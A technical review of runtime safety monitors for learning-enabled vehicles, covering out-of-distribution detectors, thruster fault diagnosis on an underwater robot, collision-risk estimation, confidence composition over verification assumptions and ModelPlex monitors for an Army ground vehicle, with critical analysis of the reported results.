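| Detector | N | False alarms (of 108) | Missed (of 92) | Average delay | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0–2 | 0 | 0.9–1.0 s | 19 ms |
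| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.9–1.0 s | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0–2 | 0 | 0.9 s | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1–2 | 0 | 0.8–1.0 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0–1 | 0 | 0.7–0.9 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0–1 | 0 | 0.6–0.7 s | 2 ms |

SVDD looks like the better choice because it detected the rain at least as quickly and needed far less computing. The distance network itself took about 4 milliseconds per image. A new image arrived every 50 milliseconds, so the autoencoder with N = 20 would have fallen behind even on a desktop with a powerful graphics card, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe both detectors as fast enough for real time.

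The tests probably included too little driving to show that false alarms would be rare on an underwater mission, which can last many hours. If each run lasted about 7 seconds, like the one Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail, the 108 ordinary runs add up to less than 13 minutes. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour at 95% confidence. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 images, and they don't mention using separate runs for the search and the final test. If they used the same runs for both, the results are somewhat optimistic.

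The test also ended each run as soon as an alarm went off, so it doesn't show whether the car could still have stopped. At 95 kilometers per hour, a car covers about 24 meters in 0.9 seconds.

Heavier rain affects the whole image, which probably makes it easier to detect than a small unfamiliar object. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports a harder test on airport images from Boeing. The training images contained airplanes and ground vehicles, and the detector had to flag people as unfamiliar. The detector combined an autoencoder with SVDD and reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85, meaning that it would rate a random image with a person as stranger than a random image without one about 85% of the time.

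Karsai and colleagues list the underwater vehicle among their test platforms and show an example labeled "Pipe Visibility Lost", but they give no underwater detection rates. Sonar and camera images have different kinds of noise, so the driving results are a poor guide to how often the monitor would raise false alarms on the seafloor. Other researchers have studied this problem for sonar. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) cites a 2023 study on out-of-distribution images from synthetic aperture sonar.

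### Diagnosing a damaged thruster

Vanderbilt did report underwater results for a different monitor, which checks a network that diagnoses thruster faults on the BlueROV2. Seaweed might partly block a thruster, or a fishing net might jam it. The network's 13 inputs are the commands to the six thrusters, their rotation speeds and the commanded change of heading. It classifies the thrusters' condition into one of 22 classes, such as "healthy" or "front left thruster at 60 to 70% of its normal efficiency".

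The monitor uses conformal prediction again, here to test whether the input fits the diagnosis. A second network maps each input to a point so that inputs from the same class land close together. The strangeness score for a class is the distance from the new point to the center of that class, divided by the distance to the nearest other center. The monitor then computes a p-value for every class. Credibility is the p-value of the network's chosen class, and confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. If the chosen class has a p-value of 0.6 and the next best has 0.05, the credibility is 0.6 and the confidence is 0.95.

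The vehicle acts on the diagnosis only if a weighted sum of the two passes a threshold:

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence > −0.1

The minus sign is odd, since Stojcsics and colleagues say that high credibility with high confidence is preferred. Under this rule, the vehicle would accept a diagnosis with a p-value of 0.05 even if another class had a p-value of 0.8. The team fitted the weights to eight test sequences, which may have contained few such cases.

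If the vehicle accepts a diagnosis of mild damage, it reduces the opposite thruster's power to match, so that it doesn't turn by itself. If the damage is severe, it switches off both thrusters. If it rejects the diagnosis, it acts as if all the thrusters were healthy. Most runtime assurance systems do the reverse and switch to a backup when they are uncertain. The vehicle's approach makes some sense, because switching off two healthy thrusters would needlessly halve the forward thrust, but it also means the vehicle doesn't respond to any fault it can't diagnose.

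In the test missions, 84% of the network's diagnoses were correct. The monitor rejected 12.5% of all diagnoses and accepted 98% of the correct ones. These figures imply that about 5.5% of the accepted diagnoses were wrong, compared with 16% without the monitor. Stojcsics and colleagues present the 98% as an improvement on the network's 84%, but the 98% is not an accuracy rate.

The team also ran 60 simulated missions through five waypoints, with three missions for each of 20 thruster faults. Without diagnosis and adjustment, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of them. With both, it failed to finish 6, all involving severe damage to a rear thruster. The vehicle adjusted its thrusters an average of 2.4 seconds after the fault. The average cross-track error was 5.75 meters without adjustment. The paper reports 1.63 meters with adjustment, but this leaves out the two faults that still caused failures.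 Including them raises the average to about 2 meters.

The missions show that the complete system works well in simulation, but not how much the monitor contributed. To measure that, the team would have had to run the same missions with the diagnosis network on and its monitor off.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

A behavior tree decides how the BlueROV2 responds to alarms. This is a program structure, originally from computer games, that repeatedly checks a set of conditions and runs the action with the highest priority. Stojcsics and colleagues describe how it responds to the monitor that checks the sonar images:

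1. When the monitor's output starts to rise, the vehicle slows to its minimum forward speed.
2. If the output keeps rising, the vehicle stops using the network's estimate of the pipe's position.
3. When the output returns to normal, the vehicle uses the estimate again and returns to full speed.

The slowdown gives conditions time to improve, as the SLOW command does in taxiing. For example, a cloud of sand may settle. The paper gives no thresholds or test results for the slowdown.

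Other conditions can override pipe tracking. The vehicle surfaces if its battery is low or a sensor fails, and it returns if it reaches the maximum distance from its starting point. If it has lost the pipe for more than 120 seconds, it circles until it detects the pipe again. The delay is long because stretches of pipe are often buried in sand, and the vehicle shouldn't stop for each one.

Buried pipes are also difficult for an input monitor. *Model Based Assurance for Autonomous Vehicles*, a student project, describes a simulated vehicle that keeps going in its last recorded direction when sand covers the pipe. If the pipe bends under the sand, the vehicle can lose it permanently. A monitor trained on missions with buried sections would classify bare sand as normal and raise no alarm, although the image doesn't show where the pipe is. The 120-second rule covers this case without measuring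 how unusual the image is.

Surfacing is the vehicle's closest equivalent to HALT. A civilian inspection robot can usually surface safely, but a military vehicle that surfaces might reveal its position or come up under a ship.

### Estimating the risk of a collision

A monitor's alarm shows that something is unusual, but not how dangerous it is. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* describes software that combines the monitors' outputs with the state of the vehicle and its surroundings to check whether the design-time guarantees still hold. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) presents the team's tool for this, which uses the same kind of barrier diagram as SGT's assurance case for taxiing but recalculates the risk continuously instead of between missions.

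For one threat with one barrier before a dangerous central event and another after it, the calculation is

collision rate = threat rate × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each barrier works in the current conditions. The chance of at least one collision within time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the collision rate.

For the BlueROV2, the threat is an obstacle closer than 30 meters, and the central event is an obstacle closer than 5 meters. In an example with invented figures, the vehicle meets two obstacles a minute. Normal avoidance, the first barrier, keeps it at least 5 meters away 90% of the time, and a last-moment maneuver prevents a collision in 80% of the remaining cases. The collision rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04 a minute, which gives a 4% chance of a collision in the next minute. If an alarm from the sonar monitor lowers the probability that normal avoidance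 works from 90% to 60%, the collision rate rises to 0.16 a minute and the chance of a collision in the next minute rises to 15%.

Like SGT's, this calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently, but ReSonAte can account for a shared cause that a monitor has detected, such as a damaged thruster that weakens both.

Hartsell and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 350 simulated underwater scenarios with obstacles of various sizes and random thruster failures. In their example, a single run, one thruster's efficiency dropped to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 25%. After the vehicle adjusted its thrusters, the estimate fell to 15%. The team was still checking whether such estimates matched actual collisions.

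The team had done that check for a simulated car, using 608 runs with rain, blurred or blocked cameras, and bright images. Runs with higher estimates had more collisions. The estimates explained the collisions much better than a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, even though the team had calculated that rate afterward from the same runs. When ReSonAte predicted more than one collision a minute, it tended to predict too many, but this error is fairly harmless because any vehicle should stop at that level of risk.

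ReSonAte takes only about 0.3 milliseconds per estimate, but the monitors that supply its data need far more computing. Adding them to the car raised processing time from 24 to 217 milliseconds per cycle and graphics memory use from 47% to 87%. Even allowing for the different ways of measuring overhead, this is far above DARPA's illustrative target of 10%.

In these tests, the BlueROV2 adjusted its thrusters in response to the fault diagnosis. ReSonAte only reported the effect on risk, and its estimate didn't control the vehicle. Hartsell and colleagues suggest surfacing when the risk exceeds a threshold, but they leave using the estimate to switch controllers or start contingency plans for future work.

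### Successive images are not independent

The statistical guarantee behind the p-values requires exchangeability, meaning that the images are equally likely to arrive in any order. Images from a moving vehicle don't meet this condition. If a rock appears in one sonar image, it will probably appear in the next one too, so one rare object can produce a long run of small p-values and look like strong evidence of a new environment.

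Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that, without a correction, M would keep growing even on familiar images. The SVDD detector therefore uses only a short window, and they assume that successive images within it differ mainly by random noise. They accept that the p-values may still not be independent, so the theoretical limit on false alarms no longer strictly applies.

For the autoencoder, they argue that the N rebuilt versions of a single image are exchangeable, which would avoid the problem. This is not convincing, because all the versions share whatever is unusual about the original image. If an image belongs to the strangest 1% of the calibration set and all ten rebuilt versions get a p-value of 0.01, M is about 180 million. An M that large would practically never occur with independent p-values, but here it could occur for one familiar image in a hundred.

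In a mild example from Cai and Koutsoukos's own test, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed limit sign badly, and the p-values dropped until the car had passed it. One of their settings used δ = 6 and τ = 156. With log M at 19, as in the example above, each image would add 13 to the total, and the alarm would go off after about 12 images, or 0.6 seconds. The high threshold therefore prevents false alarms from brief oddities, and the team found it by trial and error. The detector can still be useful, but engineers have to measure its false alarm rate instead of deriving it from the theory.

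A better solution might be to calibrate on whole missions. Engineers could run 99 independent missions in familiar conditions, record the highest value of S in each, and set the alarm threshold at the highest of those 99 values. The next mission in familiar conditions would then have at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. This bound requires the missions to be exchangeable, but it holds however closely the images within each mission are related. Running 99 missions is easy in a simulator but expensive at sea.

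### An unusual image may be harmless

An input monitor detects unfamiliar images, whether or not they cause the neural network to make an error. In their second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on the road in a driving simulation to trick a self-driving car's network into steering off course. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell from the images alone which attacks will cause a crash, and whether an attacker could fool both the network and the detector.

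To give more weight to the parts of the image that matter, Koutsoukos multiplies the autoencoder's error at each point by a saliency map, which shows how much that part of the image affects the network's output. An unfamiliar rock far from the pipe would then have little effect on the monitor's result. But the map comes from the network the monitor is meant to check. If the network fails to respond to an unfamiliar obstacle in the vehicle's path, the map may give that part of the image a low weight, and the monitor may fail to detect the obstacle.

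A monitor can also check the network's answer together with its input. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses an autoencoder that takes the network's prediction into account. This might detect an implausible answer to an ordinary image, which a monitor that examines only the image would miss.

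Engineers can also check the controller's commands instead of the images. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt dissertation (Musau, 2022), uses the Simplex approach and calculates where those commands could take the vehicle. But the calculation needs the positions of obstacles. If those come only from a sonar network, an error in that network could also make the safety check wrong, so the vehicle would still need the input monitor.

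More recent work has moved toward judging monitors by safety. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) cites Cai and Koutsoukos's detector but focuses on monitoring safety when the inputs are unfamiliar. It also cites work on adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its error limits as the data change, and on measuring how far a system's behavior is from breaking a formally stated rule.

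By this standard, the rain experiment lacks the most important results. The reported results show that the detectors found all 92 runs with heavy rain, but not how many of those runs would have ended in a collision or how often the alarm came early enough for the car to brake.

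## Underwater vehicle: testing whether a safety proof still applies

An unfamiliar sonar image may or may not endanger the vehicle. The University of Pennsylvania's team, which worked on the same underwater vehicle as Vanderbilt, started from a mathematical proof that the vehicle is safe as long as certain assumptions hold, such as that the sonar software measures distances to within a stated error. During the mission, a separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that the assumption still holds, and software combines these estimates into a single probability that the proof still applies.

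### What the proof assumes

The position paper *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, describes a vehicle with three learned components. One network tracks the pipe on the side-looking sonar, another controls the vehicle, and a detector finds obstacles in images from a front-looking sonar and estimates their distance and size. The vehicle has to follow the pipe at a constant distance and stay a set distance from any obstacle without losing the pipe.

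The team checked these requirements with Verisig, its own verification tool, which Penn Engineering's *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes. Verisig rewrites the controller network as a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and joins it to a model of the vehicle. A second program, Flow*, then calculates which states the combined model could reach. If none is unsafe, the result covers every starting state in the chosen range, including those nobody simulated.

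The network that reads the side-looking sonar was too complex to include. The team instead assumed that its estimates are accurate to within an error bound, and that the real vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, again to within a bound. The position paper lists six of the assumptions:

| Label | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A1 | The vehicle's true state is one for which the proof succeeded |
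| A2 | The vehicle moves as the model predicts |
| A3 | The obstacle detector's distance error is within its bound |
| A4 | The errors in the pipe's distance and direction are within their bounds |
| A5 | The detector misses no obstacles |
| A6 | The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there |

Some of these matter only at certain times. While the detector is reporting an obstacle, A5 is irrelevant. While it reports none, A6 is irrelevant, and so is A3, because the controller isn't using an obstacle distance. The proof therefore applies if

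(no obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A4 and A5 hold) or (obstacle reported, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 hold)

The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 swapped, almost certainly by mistake. A6 is automatically true when the detector reports nothing, and A5 is automatically true when it reports an obstacle, so a software monitor built from the printed formula would never check for missed or phantom obstacles.

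### What a confidence of 90% means

The monitors have to work indirectly because no instrument on the vehicle can measure the true distance to an obstacle to compare with the detector's answer. The team planned to check the vehicle's motion by comparing its commands with its responses, which would reveal a strong current. To check perception, the team planned to use the confidence scores that neural networks output with their answers, after correcting them. The scores need correcting because, as Penn Engineering warns, they can be very misleading when a network's answer is wrong.

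A monitor is calibrated if its reports match what happens. Of all the times it reports a confidence of 0.9, the assumption should hold 90% of the time:

P(assumption holds | monitor reports p) = p

A monitor is conservative if the assumption holds at least as often as the monitor's reported probability implies. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) measures calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups similar reports and averages the gap between reported probability and actual frequency.

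Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 confidence estimates. It gives 0.9 in 800 cases, and the assumption holds in 680 of them, or 85%. It gives 0.5 in the other 200, and the assumption holds in 120, or 60%. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.06. The monitor is overconfident only in the first group, which contributes 0.04 of that error. Cleaveland and colleagues report this part separately because overconfidence is the dangerous kind of error.

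Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds 90% of the time, a monitor that always reports 0.9 is perfectly calibrated and never gives a warning.

### Combining two monitors

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) turns the position paper's plan into a framework called CoCo. Engineers write the condition for safety as a logical formula, build a calibrated monitor for each assumption, and choose a composition function that suits the formula.

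The simplest functions come from elementary probability. If two assumptions hold independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

both hold: p₁p₂

at least one holds: p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

If they are not independent, the first formula needs a correction for the correlation r between them:

both hold: p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The second formula needs the same correction with a minus sign. The position paper proposes learning such relationships from training data and simulations.

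Suppose the pipe monitor reports 0.9 for A4, the motion monitor reports 0.8 for A2, and both are right. The probability that both assumptions hold could still be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80:

| When the assumptions fail | Correlation | Both hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never at the same time | −0.17 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Independently | 0 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Often at the same time | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
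| At the same time as often as possible | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A strong current that stirs up sand could produce the case in the third row, because it would push the vehicle off its predicted path and also spoil the sonar image. Multiplying the probabilities would then give 0.72 instead of 0.78, which is too cautious. But if the design needed only one of two sensors to work, the formula for independent failures would give 0.98 when the truth was 0.92. The actual chance of failure would be 8%, four times the estimated 2%.

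In their position paper, Ruchkin and colleagues expect that assumptions about a single component will almost always be correlated. For instance, murky water can make the obstacle detector miss obstacles, detect ones that aren't there and report meaningless distances. They say assumptions about different components are often independent, but that seems optimistic for this vehicle, since murky water would probably degrade both sonars.

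The individual confidences may also be wrong. Ruchkin and colleagues derive bounds on the calibration and conservatism of the combined monitor. The case of two independent assumptions shows how such a bound can arise. Let the monitors report p₁ and p₂ when the true probabilities are q₁ and q₂. Then

q₁q₂ − p₁p₂ = q₁(q₂ − p₂) + p₂(q₁ − p₁)

Neither q₁ nor p₂ can exceed 1, so the error in the product is at most the sum of the two monitors' errors. If the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8 and each is 0.05 too high, the true probability is 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, and the reported 0.72 is 0.08 too high. If the first is 0.05 too high and the second 0.05 too low, the true probability is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and the errors nearly cancel. Monitors that share a faulty sensor are likely to be wrong in the same direction, which makes the error in the product larger.

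The bound also gets weaker as the number of assumptions grows. When the detector reports an obstacle, five of the six assumptions matter. If each monitor can be off by 0.03, the combined confidence can be off by up to 0.15, even without any correlation.

### Results in simulation

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework in two case studies, one of which used a simulated underwater vehicle. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

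The first result is expected if the aim is to predict whether the whole vehicle is safe, because a monitor that checks only the vehicle's motion will report high confidence while the sonar is failing. A monitor trained directly to predict collisions would be a harder comparison.

The second result matters more, but it depends on which disturbances the testers chose to simulate. These monitors should do well when the disturbances violate assumptions on the list. In its account of the program's first phase, DARPA lists Pennsylvania as part of the underwater team but reports no separate result for its monitors, so the account doesn't show how they would perform at sea.

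### A broken assumption may do no harm

The proof shows that the vehicle is safe if the assumptions hold, but the vehicle may still be safe if they fail. For example, a current slightly stronger than the model allows violates A2, but a vehicle with no obstacle nearby will probably just drift a little.

Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge this in the position paper and treat the combined confidence as a lower bound on the probability of safety. If C is the probability that the assumptions hold and s is the chance of staying safe when they don't, then

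P(safe) = C + (1 − C)s

When C is 0.72, the vehicle is 97% likely to stay safe if s is 0.9, but only 78% likely if s is 0.2. The monitor reports 0.72 in both cases. A rule to abandon the mission whenever C falls below 0.8 would be sensible in the second case but wasteful in the first. The rule could trigger even when each assumption is very likely to hold, because five independent assumptions with a confidence of 0.95 each give a combined confidence of only 0.77.

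In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, a team that includes several Pennsylvania researchers trained a small neural network in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. The network coped on average with different masses but did worse as gravity increased. In many settings, the motion differed greatly from the training data while the pole stayed well within its safety limits. A monitor that checked whether the pole still had its original mass would have raised unnecessary alarms.

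The position paper's first remedy is the logical formula, which leaves out assumptions that don't currently matter. Its second is to add monitors that predict the vehicle's future states. Cleaveland and colleagues, including Ruchkin and three of his coauthors on the position paper, later predicted future states without combining assumption monitors.

Their method divides the possible states into small boxes. Before deployment, a program called a model checker computes a worst-case probability of staying safe over a fixed number of time steps, for each box and each command. During operation, a state estimator gives the probability of being in each state, and the monitor averages the stored values:

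P(safe) = Σ P(state) × stored safety value for that state and command

If the vehicle has a 70% chance of being in a state with a safety value of 0.99 and a 30% chance of being in one with a value of 0.60, the monitor reports 0.87. This number estimates safety directly, so a harmless departure from a model no longer necessarily lowers it.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on two simulated water tanks that must neither run dry nor overflow. Both tanks drain constantly, and a controller with noisy level sensors can fill only one at a time. In 74 of 500 trials, a tank ran dry or overflowed. The team compared monitors that used the estimator's single best guess, the full range of possible states, or the true state, which no real monitor would have.

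| Information used | Calibration error | Overconfident part | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| Full range of states | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.87 |
| True state | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.87 |

The low calibration errors are weaker evidence than they seem because unsafe time steps were rare. If each failed trial contributed about ten time steps of impending failure, only about 3% of all time steps were unsafe, and a monitor that always reported a 97% chance of safety would also have had almost no calibration error. The area under the ROC curve is stronger evidence because it measures how well a monitor distinguishes safe time steps from unsafe ones.

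Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that this monitor never overstates safety on average if three conditions hold. The stored values must not be too optimistic, the state estimator must be calibrated, and the monitor's output must carry no further information about safety once the true state is known. They acknowledge that they can't prove the first condition for perception, because their model of perception errors comes from simulations and reflects average behavior. They also suggest that the monitor did as well as the one given the true state because the estimator's uncertainty indicates how well it will perform in the near future. If so, the monitor's output does carry further information, which violates the third condition. The theorem may therefore not apply to this monitor, though the tests still support it.

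The computation required beforehand is another difficulty. Checking the 51,005 starting states for two tanks took about 24 hours on a large server. A third tank at the same resolution would multiply the number of states by about a hundred, so checking them would take months. An underwater vehicle near a pipe and an obstacle would have a similar problem.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* avoids the table by using a neural network to predict the vehicle's path. It then allows for the network's errors with a margin that widens after each wrong prediction and narrows slightly after each right one. The margin is set by δₜ, the miss rate the method currently aims for:

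δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the miss rate the engineers want, γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts, and eₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 if it didn't. A smaller δₜ gives a wider margin. With δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0095, and an outcome within the margin raises it by 0.0005.

This requires no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, but the guarantee covers only the long-run average. With these settings and a starting value of 0.05, the miss rate after 1,000 predictions could be as high as about 15%. The monitor also needs error-free knowledge of the vehicle's state and of all obstacles. The team tested it on simulated racing cars, where that knowledge is available. The underwater vehicle doesn't have that knowledge, which is why A3 to A6 exist.

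### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The position paper states that the combined confidence is a lower bound on safety only if the engineers have identified every assumption that could fail. Suppose the proof assumes that obstacles are stationary, but nobody lists this assumption because the seafloor obstacles in the simulator never move. If another vehicle then crosses the underwater vehicle's path, the sonar measures its distance correctly and the controller's commands have their usual effect, so every monitor reports high confidence until the vehicles collide.

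If the listed assumptions hold with probability 0.95 and the unlisted one holds independently with probability 0.8, the proof applies with probability 0.76. The monitor reports 0.95, and calibrating the existing monitors better would not correct this error. A separate monitor of the measured distance to the obstacle could still detect the danger.

Ruchkin and colleagues look for assumptions by adapting hazard analysis, in which safety engineers consider how each component might fail and what would follow. They go through the verification model's assumptions and work out when violating each one could make the vehicle unsafe. This is a sensible way to organize what engineers know, but it can easily miss a simplification that everyone takes for granted.

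Software can derive some assumptions. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, the taxiing study, separates the controller and the aircraft's motion from the camera and neural network. An algorithm then computes the least restrictive assumption about perception under which the rest of the system is safe. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks the network's outputs during operation.

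Deriving the condition with an algorithm helps with both objections. Nobody has to think of the condition, and it is no stricter than the model requires, so it should cause fewer needless alarms. But the algorithm can only find conditions that matter within the model it is given. If the model contains no moving obstacles, the derived condition won't protect against them.

In *CAREER*, the summary of a research award that runs from 2025 to 2030, Ruchkin accepts much of the objection, writing that engineers struggle to understand and formalize the assumptions behind learned components and that this severely limits monitoring. Ruchkin plans to discover relevant assumptions, validate them before and during operation, and help vehicles recover when an assumption fails. The test systems will include underwater vehicles.

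According to the position paper, recovery was also an open problem, and a vehicle must identify why its confidence dropped before it can respond well. It might slow down in murky water and wait for the sonar image to clear, but slowing down in a strong current could leave it with too little thrust to avoid the pipe.

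## Army ground vehicle and simulated quadcopter: monitors of vehicle state

Most of the assumptions the Pennsylvania team listed concerned what the sonar software reported. HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, concentrated instead on the assumption that an Army ground vehicle moves as a mathematical model predicts. HRL proved that the model is safe and designed a monitor to compare the vehicle with it. A second project, ADAM DMS, had no such proof, and its monitor learned from simulated crashes which states of a quadcopter are dangerous. Neither monitor examines a neural network's inputs or internal activity.

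### A proof about reaching a waypoint

HRL worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on the Polaris MRZR. The vehicle's existing conventional path-following software was slow, didn't always follow complex paths accurately, and felt robotic to users. HRL wanted a neural network that would drive faster and more precisely. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, describes the network and the monitor meant to check its commands.

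A separate planner gives the network a series of waypoints, each with a position, a heading, a maximum speed and an error margin. The vehicle has a minimum turning radius R, so it can't reach every waypoint. Kopylov and colleagues call a state safe if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint from it. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "safe", because the planner is responsible for avoiding obstacles.

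The team made the proof manageable by describing the vehicle with two turning points instead of its position and velocity. These points lie at distance R to the left and right of the vehicle and are the centers of the tightest circles it can drive. The waypoint has a matching pair of points, and the vehicle has reached it when each turning point is within 2ε of its match, where ε is a chosen tolerance. With R at 5 meters and ε at 0.17 meters, the vehicle still counts as having arrived if it is up to 34 centimeters away with the right heading, or up to 3.9 degrees off in heading at exactly the right place.

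A state is safe if both turning points stay out of certain zones. Put the waypoint at the origin, with the desired heading along the y-axis. One of the conditions on the left turning point (x, y) is

y² + (x − R − ε)² ≥ (2R)²

Suppose the vehicle has the right heading but is 2 meters too far to the right. Its left turning point is then at x = −3, and the condition requires the vehicle's y position to be at least 5.8 meters short of the waypoint. At that distance, the vehicle barely has room to swerve left and straighten out in time. The waypoint is therefore infeasible from 5 meters away.

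The team proved two theorems with KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof. The first is that a safe command keeps the vehicle in a safe state. The second is that, until the vehicle reaches the waypoint, every safe state has at least one safe command. The work took several months of labor, and the team believes the result is the largest safety proof ever done in KeYmaera X.

The second theorem guarantees only that some command is safe for a while, and that time could be shorter than the vehicle's control cycle. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the controller can react at any instant. It also assumes that the steering responds immediately and that the ground is flat. The theorems don't guarantee that the vehicle reaches the waypoint, since a vehicle that stops short of it never leaves the safe region.

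### How the proof carries over to a real vehicle

A tool called ModelPlex turns the proof into a monitor, a set of inequalities that a computer can check almost instantly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), funded partly through HRL's DARPA contract, explains why we can draw conclusions about the real vehicle when the inequalities hold.

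Let α be the model of one control cycle, including both the command and the resulting motion. Let J be a set of safe states. The proof, done in advance, establishes

J → [α]J

This means that if the vehicle starts in J, it will still be in J after any behavior the model allows. During operation, the monitor compares the previous measurement x with the new one, x⁺, and checks whether the model allows any behavior that leads from one to the other. If it does, the proof covers the real motion, so the new state is also in J. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to self-driving cars, describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof. The vehicle can do anything the model allows and doesn't have to follow one predicted path.

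Under the model, a truck braking before a line should slow from 10 meters per second to 9 after 0.2 seconds of full braking. If it is still moving at 9.2 because the road is wet, its behavior falls outside the model and the monitor raises an alarm. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) proposed tracking assumptions such as friction and tire condition in this way.

But the alarm comes too late for this truck, which is already braking as hard as it can and will still cross the line. Mitsch and Platzer's theorems treat a bad command differently from a bad model. The monitor can check a command before it reaches the brakes, so the backup controller can always replace a bad one in time. The monitor can detect a departure from the model only after it occurs, and the theorem guarantees recovery only if the backup controller takes over when the departure begins.

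The remedy is to build a buffer for wet roads into the model. If the model allows any braking between 4 and 5 meters per second squared, a speed of 9.2 raises no alarm because the proof covers it. Mitsch and Platzer allow for wheel slip and sensor errors in this way, by putting an interval around each commanded or measured value.

*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that ModelPlex's monitor formulas use real-number arithmetic, which a computer can't always carry out exactly. Mitsch and Platzer suggest another tool, VeriPhy, for producing verified machine code.

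### A small network that finds the ground

The waypoint proof doesn't cover obstacles, so the MRZR needed another way to find them. It used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. HRL trained a neural network to separate points on the ground from points on anything else. Serrano, Warren and Nogin (2021), in *Neural Network Architecture For Small Lidar Processing Networks For Slope Estimation*, a patent application, describe how it works:

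1. Software thins out the point cloud, which reduces noise and makes the data more like the training data.
2. For each point, it collects a patch of six neighboring points and converts their positions into angles and distances from the central one.
3. The network estimates how far the surface at that point tilts from level.
4. If the tilt is below a chosen threshold, the software labels the point as ground.

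The network has about 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the closest earlier network had 3.5 million and took in 500 points at a time. HRL could use a network this small because ordinary code does part of the geometry first. Its size lets it run without a graphics processor and, more importantly here, makes formal verification feasible.

The monitor in *Certified Control* (2021), a study of monitors for self-driving cars, had to rely on a ground detector that was too complex to verify easily and unreliable on steep or very uneven roads. A small learned component may therefore be easier to verify than the software it replaces.

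Serrano and colleagues report that they verified properties of the network, but they don't say which ones. A useful property might be that the network never labels a patch as ground if all six points lie on a steep slope. Even that wouldn't show that the vehicle can safely drive over everything labeled as ground, because the top of a crate is as level as a road. The vehicle would have to recognize the crate from its sides.

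### Results on the real MRZR

According to DARPA, HRL first used its tools to find situations in which the learned software might behave unexpectedly, and confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behavior. The team then installed the tools and the learned components on the MRZR, which had to follow a planned path and get around obstacles that the lidar network identified. DARPA also lists a monitor that measures how far the vehicle departs from the mathematical model.

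Almost none of the public results from the real vehicle have numbers attached:

| Result | Where | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints | Simple simulation | Measured by HRL |
| ModelPlex safety net worked | Simple simulation | Reported by HRL without figures |
| Driving network followed the path more closely than the older software | MRZR | Army team's comments, which HRL calls anecdotal |
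| Lidar network performed about as well as in simulation | MRZR and a remote-controlled car | Patent application, without figures |
| "Significant performance improvements" over a baseline | MRZR | DARPA's summary, without figures |

The 99% figure didn't carry over to the real vehicle. The MRZR's controls were slower and less accurate than the simulated ones, and the first network drove it badly. HRL retrained the network with a much more accurate model from Carnegie Mellon University. The Army team found that the retrained network drove more smoothly around obstacles and compared it to a student driver. It sometimes accelerated too hard and didn't feel sufficiently under control at high speed.

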